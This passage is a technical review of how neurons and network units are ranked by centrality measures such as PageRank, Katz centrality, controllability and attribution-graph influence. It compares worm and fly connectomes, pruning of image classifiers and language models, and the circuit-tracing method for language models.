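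This atlas provides a test of a simulation rather than of a centrality score. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, came closer to testing a ranking. They made one graph from the wiring of 188 head neurons and another from the measured responses, with an edge for each reliable effect. In each graph they looked for a rich club, a group of well-connected nodes that are also unusually well connected to one another.

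Only the AVE pair belonged to the rich clubs of both the wiring graph and the signalling graph. Kandiah and Shepelyansky note that earlier work had placed the AVA, AVB and AVE pairs in the wiring's rich club. If the same is true of Dvali and colleagues' wiring graph, then the neurons that led both PageRank rankings are not hubs of the measured signalling network. That would count against PageRank, but the measurements cover only the head, while AVA and AVB control motor neurons along the whole body. The signalling graph also has only 1,151 edges, against 3,250 in the wiring graph, partly because the criteria for a reliable effect are strict. Rich clubs also depend on counts of connections, so they don't test PageRank directly. A direct test would compare each neuron's reversed PageRank with the total response to stimulating it.

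Some of these failures wouldn't carry over to artificial networks, because the weights and signs there are known exactly and no signals travel outside the graph. But artificial networks also have nonlinear units, so a complete and accurate wiring diagram doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking.

### The dispute over controllability

Engineers find important nodes differently, by working out where one would have to intervene to control the system. A linear system is controllable if an operator can move it from any state to any other by sending signals to a few nodes, called drivers. Suppose neuron A sends to neurons B and C. A signal sent to A reaches both, so the operator must also send a signal to B or C to set them independently. The smallest sets of drivers are A with B and A with C, and they work equally well.

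Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, disputed another group's claim that linear controllability theory predicts the functions of neurons in the worm. If it did, one could find the important neurons without experiments by treating the connectome as a linear system in which signals enter at the sensory neurons and control the muscles.

Their main objection is that the smallest set of drivers is rarely unique. One plant-pollinator network of 84 species had about a trillion such sets. They therefore scored each node by the probability that it belongs to a smallest set chosen at random. In the three-neuron example, A scores 1, and B and C score ½ each.

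They compared this score with simulations of ecosystems that had collapsed. In each simulation, they held one pollinator species at a healthy level and measured how easily the rest recovered. Species with many connections helped most, but the linear theory gave higher scores to species with few. The correlation between the two measures was negative in most of the 43 ecosystems. In part of a yeast gene network, some genes that couldn't restore the network at all had more than an 80% chance of being drivers.

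For the worm, the linear score was nearly the same for all neurons, which makes it useless for ranking them. Muscle cells scored almost twice as high as motor neurons on average, although control signals flow from neurons to muscles. Muscle cells that share motor neurons are like B and C, which can be drivers because no other node can set them independently. A high score means that a node is hard to control from elsewhere, not that it has a large effect on the network.

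The rebuttal is convincing about this score, but it doesn't settle the original claim. Jiang and Lai had no nonlinear model of the worm to compare with, so their evidence of opposite rankings comes from ecosystems and yeast. Controllability can also yield predictions in other ways. For example, one could delete a neuron from the graph and count how many muscle cells remain controllable, which is much closer to an ablation. Deletions could have different effects even if all neurons are almost equally likely to be drivers. A linear model of a nonlinear worm can also be wrong about the details and still put neurons in roughly the right order, and only experiments can show whether it does.

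### The influence metric for the fly

A recent score for the fruit fly is also based on a linear model. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped the brain and nerve cord of an adult fly, which together have about 160,000 neurons. Their score estimates how strongly any neuron in the connectome affects any other. They call it influence, but it is not the same as Masuda and colleagues' score.

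The weight from one neuron to another is the number of synapses between them, divided by the total number of input synapses on the receiver. Bates and colleagues leave out connections with fewer than five synapses, since many of these could be errors. They then imagine sending a constant signal s into a source neuron. Each neuron's activity rises with the weighted sum of its inputs and otherwise decays towards zero. If W is the matrix of weights, the activities eventually settle at

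r = s + Ws + W²s + W³s + … = (I − W)⁻¹s.

This is the same sum over paths as in Katz centrality, with the signal itself added as the first term. Katz centrality adds up a node's effects on all other nodes to get one score, whereas Bates and colleagues keep the effect on each target separate.

To make the sum converge, they scale the whole matrix so that its largest real eigenvalue is 0.99. With no negative weights, this is equivalent to Katz centrality with α at 99% of its upper limit. Long paths therefore contribute a lot to the sum, and activity that matches the leading eigenvector grows to 100 times the original signal.

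Katz rankings approach the eigenvector ranking near this limit, but 0.99 is apparently not close enough for a few eigenvectors to determine the fly's scores. Bates and colleagues found that even the top 1,000 eigenvectors didn't approximate the full model well enough.

The activities shrink roughly exponentially with the number of steps from the source, so the last stage takes their logarithm and adds 24 to make the scores non-negative. Suppose the source provides half of one neuron's input, and that neuron provides a fifth of another's input. If we ignore the rescaling and any other paths, the two neurons' activities are 0.5 and 0.1, and their final scores, using natural logarithms, are 23.3 and 21.7. Over the whole connectome, the most common score was 20 for pairs with a direct connection and 5 for other pairs.

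Summing over paths finds strong effects that a list of direct connections would miss. Bates and colleagues set a threshold at the score that three quarters of direct connections from sensory neurons exceed. About 220,000 pairs starting from sensory neurons scored above this threshold, and two thirds of them had no direct connection.

However, dividing by the receiver's total input can misstate a unit's influence. In the earlier example of hidden units p and q, it would give p three times as much influence on the output as q, even though removing either has the same effect. The strength of each synapse in the fly is unknown, so some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid, but it is unnecessary in an artificial network because the weights are known.

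The metric also treats all connections as positive by default. Bates and colleagues justify this by noting that the signs of many connections are unknown, especially those that use glutamate or dopamine, and that inhibitory neurons can also drive behaviour, by inhibiting other inhibitory neurons or by pausing. They also intend the score as a measure of distance through the network, and distances have no sign. This makes sense for tracing routes, but a high score doesn't show whether a neuron activates or silences its target, and excitatory and inhibitory paths between the same two neurons add up instead of cancelling.

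Bates and colleagues checked the metric against two existing measures of how many steps separate neurons. For signals starting from the fly's smell receptors, the score fell almost linearly as the number of steps increased (R² = 0.94). This confirms that the metric is a fast substitute for the older measures, which was one of its aims. All of these measures are calculated from the wiring, so their agreement isn't evidence that the scores match real neural activity. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the scores "are no substitute for experiments".

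Kandiah and Shepelyansky's check of a similar score for the worm had the same weakness. Their score, ImpactRank, is a personalised PageRank that restarts at a single neuron. They tried it on the interneuron RMGL and judged it correct because RMGL has links with the top-ranked neurons.

The fly model could face a harder test, because it also predicts what ablation would do. Let G(t, s) be the entry of (I − W)⁻¹ that gives the effect of source s on target t. If an experimenter removes neuron u, which is neither the source nor the target, the model predicts that the effect of s on t falls by

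G(u, s) × G(t, u) / G(u, u).

The first factor adds up all paths from the source to u, and the second adds up all paths from u to the target. Both include any loops that return to u, so the formula divides by G(u, u) to avoid counting them twice. Suppose s sends to u with weight 1, u sends to t with weight 1, and u sends to itself with weight 0.5. Then all three entries are 2, and the formula gives 2, which is the whole effect of s on t. Without the division, it would give 4. In a feedforward network, G(u, u) is always 1, and the formula reduces to the product of path totals in the previous section. Biologists can already silence chosen neurons in flies, so they could test these predictions in the animal.

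## Ranking the units of trained networks from weights and correlations

Rankings are much easier to test in an artificial network than in a worm or a fly, because researchers can remove any unit within seconds. They still have to choose the graph's edges. The obvious choice is the network's own weights, but some researchers instead link units that have similar weights or tend to be active together. The next section covers edges computed for a single prompt.

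### PageRank on the weights

Hoffmann and colleagues designed a score called MLP-Rank for pruning, which means removing units to make a network smaller and faster. It applies a modified PageRank to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), feedforward networks in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The edges are the absolute values of the network's weights, so inhibitory connections count the same as excitatory ones (a later section covers the cost of this). The score of unit i in a layer of m units is

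φᵢ = γ Σⱼ (θ |wᵢⱼ| / Sⱼ + (1 − θ) / m) φⱼ + (1 − γ) aᵢ / (a₁ + … + aₘ).

The sum runs over the units j of the previous layer, where φⱼ is the score of j, wᵢⱼ the weight from j to i, and Sⱼ the out-strength of j. The damping factor is γ. The setting θ, between 0 and 1, determines how far j divides its score according to its weights instead of evenly. The last term is the restart. To get aᵢ, Hoffmann and colleagues run the network on sample inputs and take the norm of unit i's activations (the square root of the sum of their squares).

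The walker restarts more often at active units. Biases and activation functions such as ReLU affect the score only through these restarts. The restart shares sum to 1 within each layer rather than across the whole network, because Hoffmann and colleagues remove the same fraction of units from every layer and only need to compare units in the same layer.

They use absolute weights so that repeated multiplication converges to positive scores. In a network without loops, a single sweep from input to output gives every score, so convergence isn't a problem. But signed weights could still produce negative scores or an Sⱼ of zero.

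Because the sweep runs from input to output, a unit's score depends on its senders, the weights into it and its own activation, but not on its outgoing weights. In the earlier example, hidden unit p has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, and q has the reverse. With an input of 1 and θ = 1, the walker's shares are 0.25 for p and 0.75 for q. The activations are 1 and 3, so the restart shares are the same. MLP-Rank therefore scores q three times as high as p for any γ, although removing either unit halves the output. If we cut the connection from q to the output, q keeps its high score even though removing q no longer changes the output.

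Training may make this problem smaller than the example suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their networks with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. A ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output, and the penalty is smallest when the two sets have equal sums of squares. In the example, weight decay would push all four weights towards √3, and MLP-Rank would then correctly give p and q equal scores. In general, weight decay makes units with large incoming weights more likely to have large outgoing weights.

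### How much the graph adds

Hoffmann and colleagues tested MLP-Rank on four image classifiers with two, three, six and twelve layers, each trained on a different dataset. They removed 10% to 50% of the units in each layer, without retraining, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. For comparison, they removed units at random, by L1 norm (the sum of a unit's absolute weights) and by activation alone. These are the average percentages of the original accuracy that remained:

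| Units removed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Rank | 91.7 | 78.7 | 66.3 | 54.5 | 45.0 |
| Activation alone | 88.4 | 77.4 | 65.3 | 54.3 | 44.4 |
| L1 norm | 90.3 | 77.0 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 41.3 |
| Random | 85.4 | 72.4 | 53.9 | 44.9 | 32.9 |

Hoffmann and colleagues report that MLP-Rank retained 13.64% more accuracy than random removal, 3.42% more than the L1 norm and 1.19% more than activation alone. These are relative gains, averaged over the five pruning levels and over both top-1 accuracy, which the table shows, and top-5 accuracy, where the correct class can be any of the classifier's first five answers.

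The comparison with activation alone matters most, because setting γ to 0 removes the graph from MLP-Rank and leaves only the activation norms. In the table, MLP-Rank beats random removal by an average of 9.3 percentage points and beats activation alone by 1.3. Activation alone therefore accounts for about 86% of MLP-Rank's lead over random removal.

The averages combine very different results from the individual networks. On the three-layer network, activation alone did at least as well as MLP-Rank at every level of removal, and was 6.3 points ahead with 20% of the units removed. On the six-layer network, MLP-Rank was 7.8 points ahead at 10% removal, but the two were almost level at 30% and 40%. On the twelve-layer network, MLP-Rank led by about 5 points up to 30% and then fell slightly behind. The graph may help most when few units are removed from a deep network, perhaps because a deep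 network has more indirect connections for PageRank to count. But the evidence for this is weak, since there was only one trained network of each depth, and each had its own dataset.

The experiment also leaves out the most interesting comparison, the same score with the edges reversed. Reversed PageRank would take outgoing weights into account, and combining it with activation norms would bring the score closer to a unit's contribution to the output.

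### A language model as one long chain

LLM-Rank extends the method to transformers. Each transformer block contains an attention part and a feedforward part. Hoffmann and colleagues joined all the feedforward parts into one long MLP and left out attention. They argued that attention makes only incremental changes, because skip connections add each part's input to its output. The activation norms still come from the complete model, so they reflect attention indirectly.

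However, skip connections also let an early block affect a much later one directly. In the chain, that influence has to pass through every feedforward part in between, so the graph omits many of the shortest routes through the model.

Hoffmann and colleagues pruned a three-billion-parameter language model and tested it on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They compared LLM-Rank with the L1 norm and with SliceGPT, which deletes rows and columns from the weight matrices in both parts of each block. The unpruned model averaged 53.3%. With 5% of the parameters removed, the average was 49.5% with LLM-Rank, 43.5% with SliceGPT and 32.7% with the L1 norm. With 10% removed, the averages were 43.7%, 36.0% and 32.3%, in the same order.

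Four of the benchmarks offer about four options per question and two offer two, so blind guessing would average about 33%. Pruning by L1 norm therefore reduced the model to guessing at the lightest pruning level, and all three methods scored at or near chance once 20% of the parameters were gone. Differences beyond that point mean little, including SliceGPT's small lead at 30%. LLM-Rank also had a harder task at high pruning levels because it removes only feedforward units, so it has to remove about 80% of the feedforward parameters to remove 40% of the whole model.

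LLM-Rank clearly beat SliceGPT at 5% and 10%. But it wasn't compared with activation alone, which had accounted for most of MLP-Rank's success on the image classifiers, so the result doesn't show whether the graph contributed anything.

*Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (2026) also treats a network as a weighted directed graph of neurons, but scores connections instead of units. It uses Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the neighbourhoods of the two neurons that a connection joins.

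### Pruning with Katz centrality

Hoffmann and colleagues name one direct predecessor, by Li, Chu and Qiao (2020), who ranked hidden neurons by Katz centrality in small-world feedforward networks, where a rewiring rule replaces some of the regular connections. If a neuron's centrality fell below a threshold, Li, Chu and Qiao merged it with the neuron in the same layer most correlated with it. They tested the method on tasks including approximating a rapidly changing function, predicting time series and modelling a wastewater treatment plant, and reported better generalisation and shorter training.

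Merging neurons is a sensible way to make a network smaller, but it makes the results harder to interpret. The surviving neuron can take over part of the absorbed neuron's function, and training adjusts the remaining weights. So a good result doesn't show that the network could have done without the low-ranked neuron's contribution. It could also mean that the merged neurons had similar functions.

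### Graphs of similar units

Li and colleagues treated the neuron most similar to a low-ranked one as its natural replacement. Chowdhury, Katlariwala and Kashyap (2025), in *Effective Fine-Tuning with Eigenvector Centrality Based Pruning*, instead treat similarity as a reason to keep a unit. They prune an image classifier trained on a large dataset, then fine-tune it (train it further) on a smaller one.

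Their graph links units in the same fully connected layer, although the network itself has no connections between such units. They draw an edge between two units if the cosine similarity of their lists of incoming weights exceeds a threshold. This similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular. The edges run both ways, so eigenvector centrality doesn't collapse to zero as it does on a feedforward network's own weights. They remove the units with the lowest scores first.

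Chowdhury and colleagues pruned 30% of the units in VGG16, an image classifier, and fine-tuned it to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. Its accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 30.9% for fine-tuning without pruning and 28.7% for a method that prunes by weight size. On an easier set of five flower types, the three results were much closer, at 81.8%, 80.4% and 80.5%.

These gains are poor evidence that the ranking found the important units. Accuracy on the 102 flowers was 46.8% after removing half of the units and 45.5% after removing nine tenths. This difference is so small that the benefit may come from training a smaller layer on little data, regardless of which units remain. The experiments did not test this by keeping a random selection of units for comparison. They also measured accuracy only after fine-tuning, over two runs at most.

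A more basic objection is that a unit is central in this graph if many others have nearly the same weights, which may make it the easiest to replace. Suppose a layer has four ReLU units with no biases. Units 1, 2 and 3 each copy an input x, unit 4 copies an input z, and the output is the sum of all four. If x and z are both 1, the output is 4, and removing any one unit lowers it to 3.

In the similarity graph, units 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and unit 4 has no edges. Eigenvector centrality gives the first three units equal scores and unit 4 zero, so pruning removes unit 4 first. The layer then carries no information about z until further training builds a new connection to z. If we remove unit 1 instead, doubling the outgoing weight of unit 2 restores the output exactly.

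With half of the units removed, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 48.3% as Chowdhury and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8. This result may not count against the objection, even though a high threshold leaves edges only between near-copies. A high threshold can also leave many units with no edges and a tied score of zero, which makes the choice among them arbitrary.

He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models*, tested more directly whether closely related units are interchangeable. They studied models that answer questions about images, and measured how strongly the activities of two units in the same layer correlate over the tokens of an input. They then replaced the activity of one unit with that of a strongly correlated partner. Accuracy hardly fell, and sometimes rose slightly. Substituting random values lowered accuracy moderately,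 and substituting the partner's activity with its sign reversed lowered it the most.

This supports the objection, at least for the pairs they tested. But He and colleagues also found that highly connected units matter. They ranked units by strength, the sum of a unit's absolute correlations with all other units in the layer, and zeroed the top 1%. This lowered accuracy more than zeroing the 1% with the largest activations or a random 1%. They did this in two models, at the one layer in each where zeroing had the strongest effect.

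The two findings are compatible, since zeroing a block of top-ranked units can do great damage even when each unit is replaceable. Similarity puts copies next to each other in the ranking, so zeroing the block also removes the units' substitutes. In the four-unit example, units 2 and 3 can easily replace unit 1, but zeroing all three removes all the network's information about x.

### Graphs of correlated activity

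In *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) studied a similar graph that covers all layers at once, including the output. They took this concept, which they call a co-activation graph, from earlier exploratory work. They ran an image classifier on its test images, recorded one activation per unit and image, and calculated the Spearman correlation for every pair of units, which measures whether two units tend to rank the images in the same order. They kept only correlations above 0.3. For a classifier with 4,012 units, this left 184,144 edges, about 2% of all pairs.

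They tested PageRank on this graph by removing units one at a time from the top of the ranking, measuring accuracy after each removal, and then doing the same from the bottom. In all three classifiers, accuracy fell sharply when they started from the top and stayed stable for longer when they started from the bottom. Ranking by strength was much less reliable. It worked on photographs of animals and vehicles, made no clear difference on handwritten digits, and gave the reverse of the expected result on pictures of clothing.

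This difference is surprising, because on a connected graph whose edges run both ways, PageRank without restarts is exactly proportional to strength. Restarts must therefore cause the difference. Suppose a graph has links of weight 1 and contains two separate groups: ten units that all link to one another, and three units in which a middle unit links to the other two. Each of the ten has strength 9, and the middle unit of the three has strength 2. But with d = 0.85 and uniform restarts, the middle unit's PageRank is 1.46 times that of each of the ten. Walkers restart in each group in proportion to its size, so a unit's score depends on how its strength compares with that of its neighbours.

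Strength thus favours members of the largest group of similar units, while PageRank with restarts also gives high scores to the leading units of small groups. If members of a large group can replace one another, this difference could explain why PageRank did better. It may not be the full explanation, because the units with high PageRank seem to lie in dense regions of the clothing graph as drawn by Horta and colleagues.

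A correlation doesn't show dependence, whichever score one uses. Suppose an input x feeds units g and h with weight 1, and only g connects to the output. For positive x, g, h and the output rise and fall together, so their pairwise correlations are all 1 and they tie on PageRank. Yet removing g reduces the output to zero, while removing h leaves it unchanged. The graph is also undirected, so it can't distinguish a unit that drives the output from one that responds to the same input.

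A network may also rely on a unit that has the same activation for every image, as if it were a bias, even though that unit correlates with nothing. Since Horta and colleagues discard negative correlations, a unit that strongly inhibits the output may have no edge to it.

The evidence that their ranking finds important units therefore comes from the removals. These are a good test because they removed units from both ends of the ranking without retraining the network. But they compared PageRank only with strength, so it is unclear whether PageRank would also beat a ranking by activation, which needs no graph and performed nearly as well as MLP-Rank.

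Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, applied the method to networks that choose actions. One network controlled a simulated taxi that had to deliver passengers before running out of fuel. A program that checks every situation the taxi can reach produced a set of 12 situations for completing one job and a set of 206 for completing two. They made a co-activation graph from each set and ranked the neurons by PageRank. The top neuron was in the first hidden layer for one job and in the third for two.

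With so little data, this difference could be a coincidence. Over 12 independent observations, the correlation between two unrelated neurons exceeds 0.3 about one time in six. Gross and Spieker checked part of the ranking by removing units, but they removed only inputs, not hidden neurons. They cut the connections from the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed, which were the top-ranked inputs for two jobs, and the taxi's chance of finishing both jobs fell to 25%. Without the destination, the taxi would be expected to fail, and they didn't compare this result with cutting low-ranked inputs.

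### Centrality in 4,000 networks

In *Structure and Performance of Fully Connected Neural Networks*, Scabini and Bruno (2021) found that centrality is related to accuracy, but they compared whole networks instead of units. They trained 1,000 networks on each of four image datasets. All the networks had two hidden layers, of 200 and 100 units, and those trained on the same dataset differed only in their random initial weights. They ignored the direction of the connections, calculated eight centralities for every hidden unit, and averaged each centrality over each layer.

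On pictures of clothing, the best 100 networks had an average accuracy of 81%, and the worst 100 had 28%. Scabini and Bruno plotted each network's average centrality in one hidden layer against its average in the other. For several centralities, including the sum of a unit's signed weights, a straight line almost separated the two groups.

This doesn't mean that a network depends on its central units. Scabini and Bruno removed no units, and an average over a layer doesn't show which of its units matter. The initial weights may also have affected both the centralities and the accuracy. Networks that performed poorly had more units with a high subgraph centrality, a score that adds up the walks from a unit back to itself. Scabini and Bruno suggest that these units may be saturated because training failed, so a high score could be a sign of damage. A feedforward network has such walks only if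 the direction of its connections is ignored.

### What pruning results can show

If a network still works after losing its lowest-ranked units, it can do without those units as a group, but this is little evidence that the remaining units are in the right order. Suppose five of a network's ten units do nothing, and the other five matter to very different degrees. Any ranking that puts the five useless units last passes a test that removes half of the units, whichever of the 120 possible orders it gives the other five. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) uses this kind of test, ranking the neurons in a language model's feedforward blocks by how selective they are for a task and removing the lowest 5% to 35%.

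Retraining after each removal weakens the evidence further, because the remaining units can learn to compensate. *Centrality-Based Pruning for Efficient Echo State Networks* (2026), a paper on networks with loops, retrains the output weights this way. A better test of dependence is to remove units from both ends of the ranking and measure the damage before any retraining.

In *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, Wang (2026) ranked the units of a small classifier of handwritten digits. Wang makes two graphs of each layer, both of which link units that respond similarly to the sample inputs. One graph uses the total input each unit receives, and the other uses its activation after a fixed function such as ReLU is applied. A unit scores highly if its relationships with its neighbours change a lot between the two graphs. Removing small groups of high-scoring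 units lowered accuracy by 0.719 percentage points more than removing groups of low-scoring ones.

This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹³), but it is small, and the test didn't compare the score with simpler ones. A ReLU that is always on leaves its total unchanged, so a group of such units would also tend to score low even if the output depended heavily on them.

In *Supernodes and Halos*, Cherilyn and Safaai (2026) scored the feedforward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the slope of the model's loss with respect to that activation, squared the result and averaged it over many tokens. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the text, so the score includes a neuron's effect on the rest of the network after it, which MLP-Rank omits. In a typical layer, the top 1% of neurons,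 which Cherilyn and Safaai call supernodes, accounted for 59% of the total score.

They then removed half of the feedforward neurons in several ways, without retraining. The unpruned model had a perplexity of 6.2. Deliberately including the supernodes among the removed neurons raised perplexity above 800,000. Standard pruning methods removed 20% to 42% of the supernodes and raised perplexity to between several hundred and several thousand. One of these methods, an adaptation of Wanda, combines weights and activations much as a simple version of MLP-Rank would, and it raised perplexity to 989. When they protected all supernodes, perplexity was about 55.

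So a successful pruning experiment shows that few of the vital units were near the bottom of the ranking, but it doesn't uniquely identify those units. Cherilyn and Safaai found that protecting the neurons with the strongest activations instead of the supernodes could also work well, even though the two groups overlapped only weakly.

Their experiments also provide some support for drawing edges from weights, since the weights helped predict which units an intervention would affect, at least in the next layer. They identified the neurons in each layer that receive an unusually large share of their incoming weight from the places where the previous layer's supernodes write their output. When they zeroed those places, the activations of these neurons changed 1.9 times as much as those of randomly chosen neurons.

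The model could do without these receiving neurons only if enough other neurons remained. With half of the feedforward neurons gone, removing the receivers first did no more harm than following the usual ranking. With 70% gone, it raised perplexity from 629 to 1,221. Cherilyn and Safaai propose that the receivers partly duplicate one another, and that the model needs them once it has too little spare capacity.

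*CoCurve* (2026) addresses such combined effects by linking units whose individual perturbations change the output in similar directions. If removing either of two units shifts the output by 1 in the same direction, removing both shifts it by 2, so the squared error is 4, compared with 1 for removing either alone. If the shifts are in opposite directions, they cancel. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, *CoCurve* finds the strongest links between nearby layers, but also many between attention and feedforward units. These links describe how units affect the output, unlike correlations between their activities.

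The ranking also depends on the text used for the measurements. Cherilyn and Safaai identified supernodes separately on encyclopedia articles, web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Each kind of text produced a small group of neurons with very high scores, but when two of these groups were compared, on average only about 6% of the neurons in at least one group were in both. A ranking computed from the weights alone would be the same for all four kinds of text.

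## Ranking the parts of a language model with attribution graphs

Researchers build a new attribution graph for each prompt, so a ranking based on it can reflect how dependence varies with the text, which a ranking from fixed weights cannot do. The graph's edges show how much each active part of the model contributed to each later part on that prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, build these graphs. The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers rank the nodes and keep only the top ones. The ranking is a form of reversed PageRank.

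### From a prompt to a graph

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated concepts, so Ameisen and colleagues rank learned features instead. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feedforward parts. Each of its features reads the model's internal state at one layer and helps reproduce the feedforward output at that layer and every later one. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises activating many features at once. The largest transcoder for their 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active per token.

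Substituting these features for the feedforward parts gives a replacement model. On a varied set of prompts, its predicted next token matched the original model's only half the time. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back into the replacement model, so that its output matches the original's exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, holding fixed how strongly each position in the text draws on each earlier one. With frozen patterns, attention only multiplies activations by constants, so the graph can include it.

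The graph has a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature at each position, each error and each likely next token. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of the source and wₛₜ is its effective weight on the target. The effective weight adds up all routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and an effective weight of 1.5 has an edge of 3. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.

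One prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Its attribution graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter to features that promote "DAG".

### Influence as a walk backwards from the output

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. Let A be the resulting matrix, with targets in the rows and sources in the columns. The total weight of all paths between each pair of nodes is then

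B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

This is Katz's matrix T with α = 1. If w lists the probability of each possible next token, with zeros for all other nodes, then wᵀB gives each node's influence on the output as an average of the output rows of B, weighted by probability.

The published pseudocode multiplies in the other order, Bw, which doesn't fit its definition of A. The rows of A are targets, so Bw adds up paths that start at the output nodes. These nodes have no outgoing edges, so every score would be zero.

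Suppose a graph has a token T, an error node E, two features F and G, and two possible next tokens, Y with probability 0.8 and Z with probability 0.2. These are the edges, with each node's share of the target's input in brackets:

| | from T | from E | from F | from G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **to F** | 5 (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to G** | 1 (0.25) | 1 (0.25) | 2 (0.5) | 0 |
| **to Y** | 0 | 0 | 6 (0.75) | −2 (0.25) |
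| **to Z** | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.25) | 3 (0.75) |

G's influence is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35. F has a direct influence of 0.65 plus half of G's influence, for a total of 0.825. T's influence is 0.825 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.9125, and E's is 0.0875.

These numbers also describe a random walk. The walker starts at Y or Z with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and at each step moves back to one of the current node's senders with probability equal to that sender's share. The walk ends at a node with no inputs, which is always a token or an error. Since the graph has no loops, the walker can't visit a node twice, so a node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it. F's score means that 82.5% of walks pass through F.

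This is reversed PageRank with restarts at the outputs and no damping. If P is the transpose of A, the scores are Pw + P²w + P³w + …, which differs from the earlier PageRank sum with v = w and d = 1 only in the overall scale and the missing first term. That term affects only the output nodes, so both sums rank all other nodes in the same order.

### Why normalising works here

Normalising a network's weights discards their scale, which made the earlier random walks unreliable. Attribution edges restore the scale because they include activations. In the earlier example of hidden units p and q, both edges into the output have a value of 3, so each unit correctly gets half of the influence.

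The same reasoning works for longer paths. Suppose an input of 1 feeds a unit m with weight 2, and m feeds the output with weight 2. Then m is 2 and the output is 4. The two edges are 2 and 4, and their product is 8, which is twice the output. The product is too large because the activation of m counts twice, once as the result of the first edge and once as a factor in the second. Dividing the first edge by m's total input cancels the duplicate. For any path from s through m to an output y, the product of the shares is

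(aₛwₛₘ / aₘ) × (aₘwₘᵧ / y) = aₛwₛₘwₘᵧ / y,

which is the fraction of the output that this path carries.

If all edges are positive, biases are zero and no unit switches off, a unit's influence on a single output equals the fraction of that output lost when the unit is set to zero. For path products to be correct, weights must stay unnormalised but attributions must be normalised. Real attribution graphs also have negative edges, and taking absolute values hides any cancellation between positive and negative paths.

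### Cutting the graph down

Ameisen and colleagues sort the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until these account for 80% of the total influence. They score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence. This score is the probability that the walker uses the edge. They keep the highest-scoring edges until these account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

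The thresholds are arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, and they chose them by hand to keep graphs readable. On a similar acronym prompt, these were the effects of changing the node threshold:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the influential nodes comes from tokens and features still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

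Keeping 80% of the total influence doesn't mean explaining 80% of the output. In the small example, T and F have 79.9% of the total, so G falls outside the cut-off, although 35% of walks pass through it. The total counts a walk once for every node it visits, so nodes on long paths make up a larger share of it.

### Checks on 20 prompts

Ameisen and colleagues tested the ranking by removing each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted this change best. The direct edge to the output, which ignores indirect paths, came second, and the feature's activation came last. This is stronger evidence for using a graph than the MLP-Rank experiments, where activation alone did almost as well as the graph.

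They also tested influence between pairs of features by removing the earlier feature and measuring the relative change in the later one. The rank correlation between influence and this change was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or the reverse.

But the interventions make the second test easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues alter a feature's output over a range of layers and hold all feedforward outputs in that range at the resulting values, so the change can't spread from feature to feature until after that range. With attention frozen as well, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear and its weight is already known, so the experiment is almost certain to confirm it. Only the indirect effects are a real test, but the 0.72 covers both direct and indirect effects.

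The choice of range also affects the result. For pairs of features, they used the earlier feature's own layer and the next two, a choice they also call arbitrary. For effects on the output, they tried several ranges.

The method is weakest at measuring indirect effects over many layers. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the corrected replacement model and the original model in the same way, the changes one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably from layer to layer. Early features depend on these long paths to reach the output, so their ranks are probably less reliable than those of late features.

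Removing features one at a time is also a weak test when the features are redundant. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that most ablations of single features in a cross-layer transcoder had no effect. In the two-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2-2B, only about 185 features on average had a nonzero effect, so single ablations couldn't rank the rest. A feature may therefore have a positive influence score even though the model can do without it. Ameisen and colleagues had a similar difficulty in their case studies, where they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation to change the model's answer.

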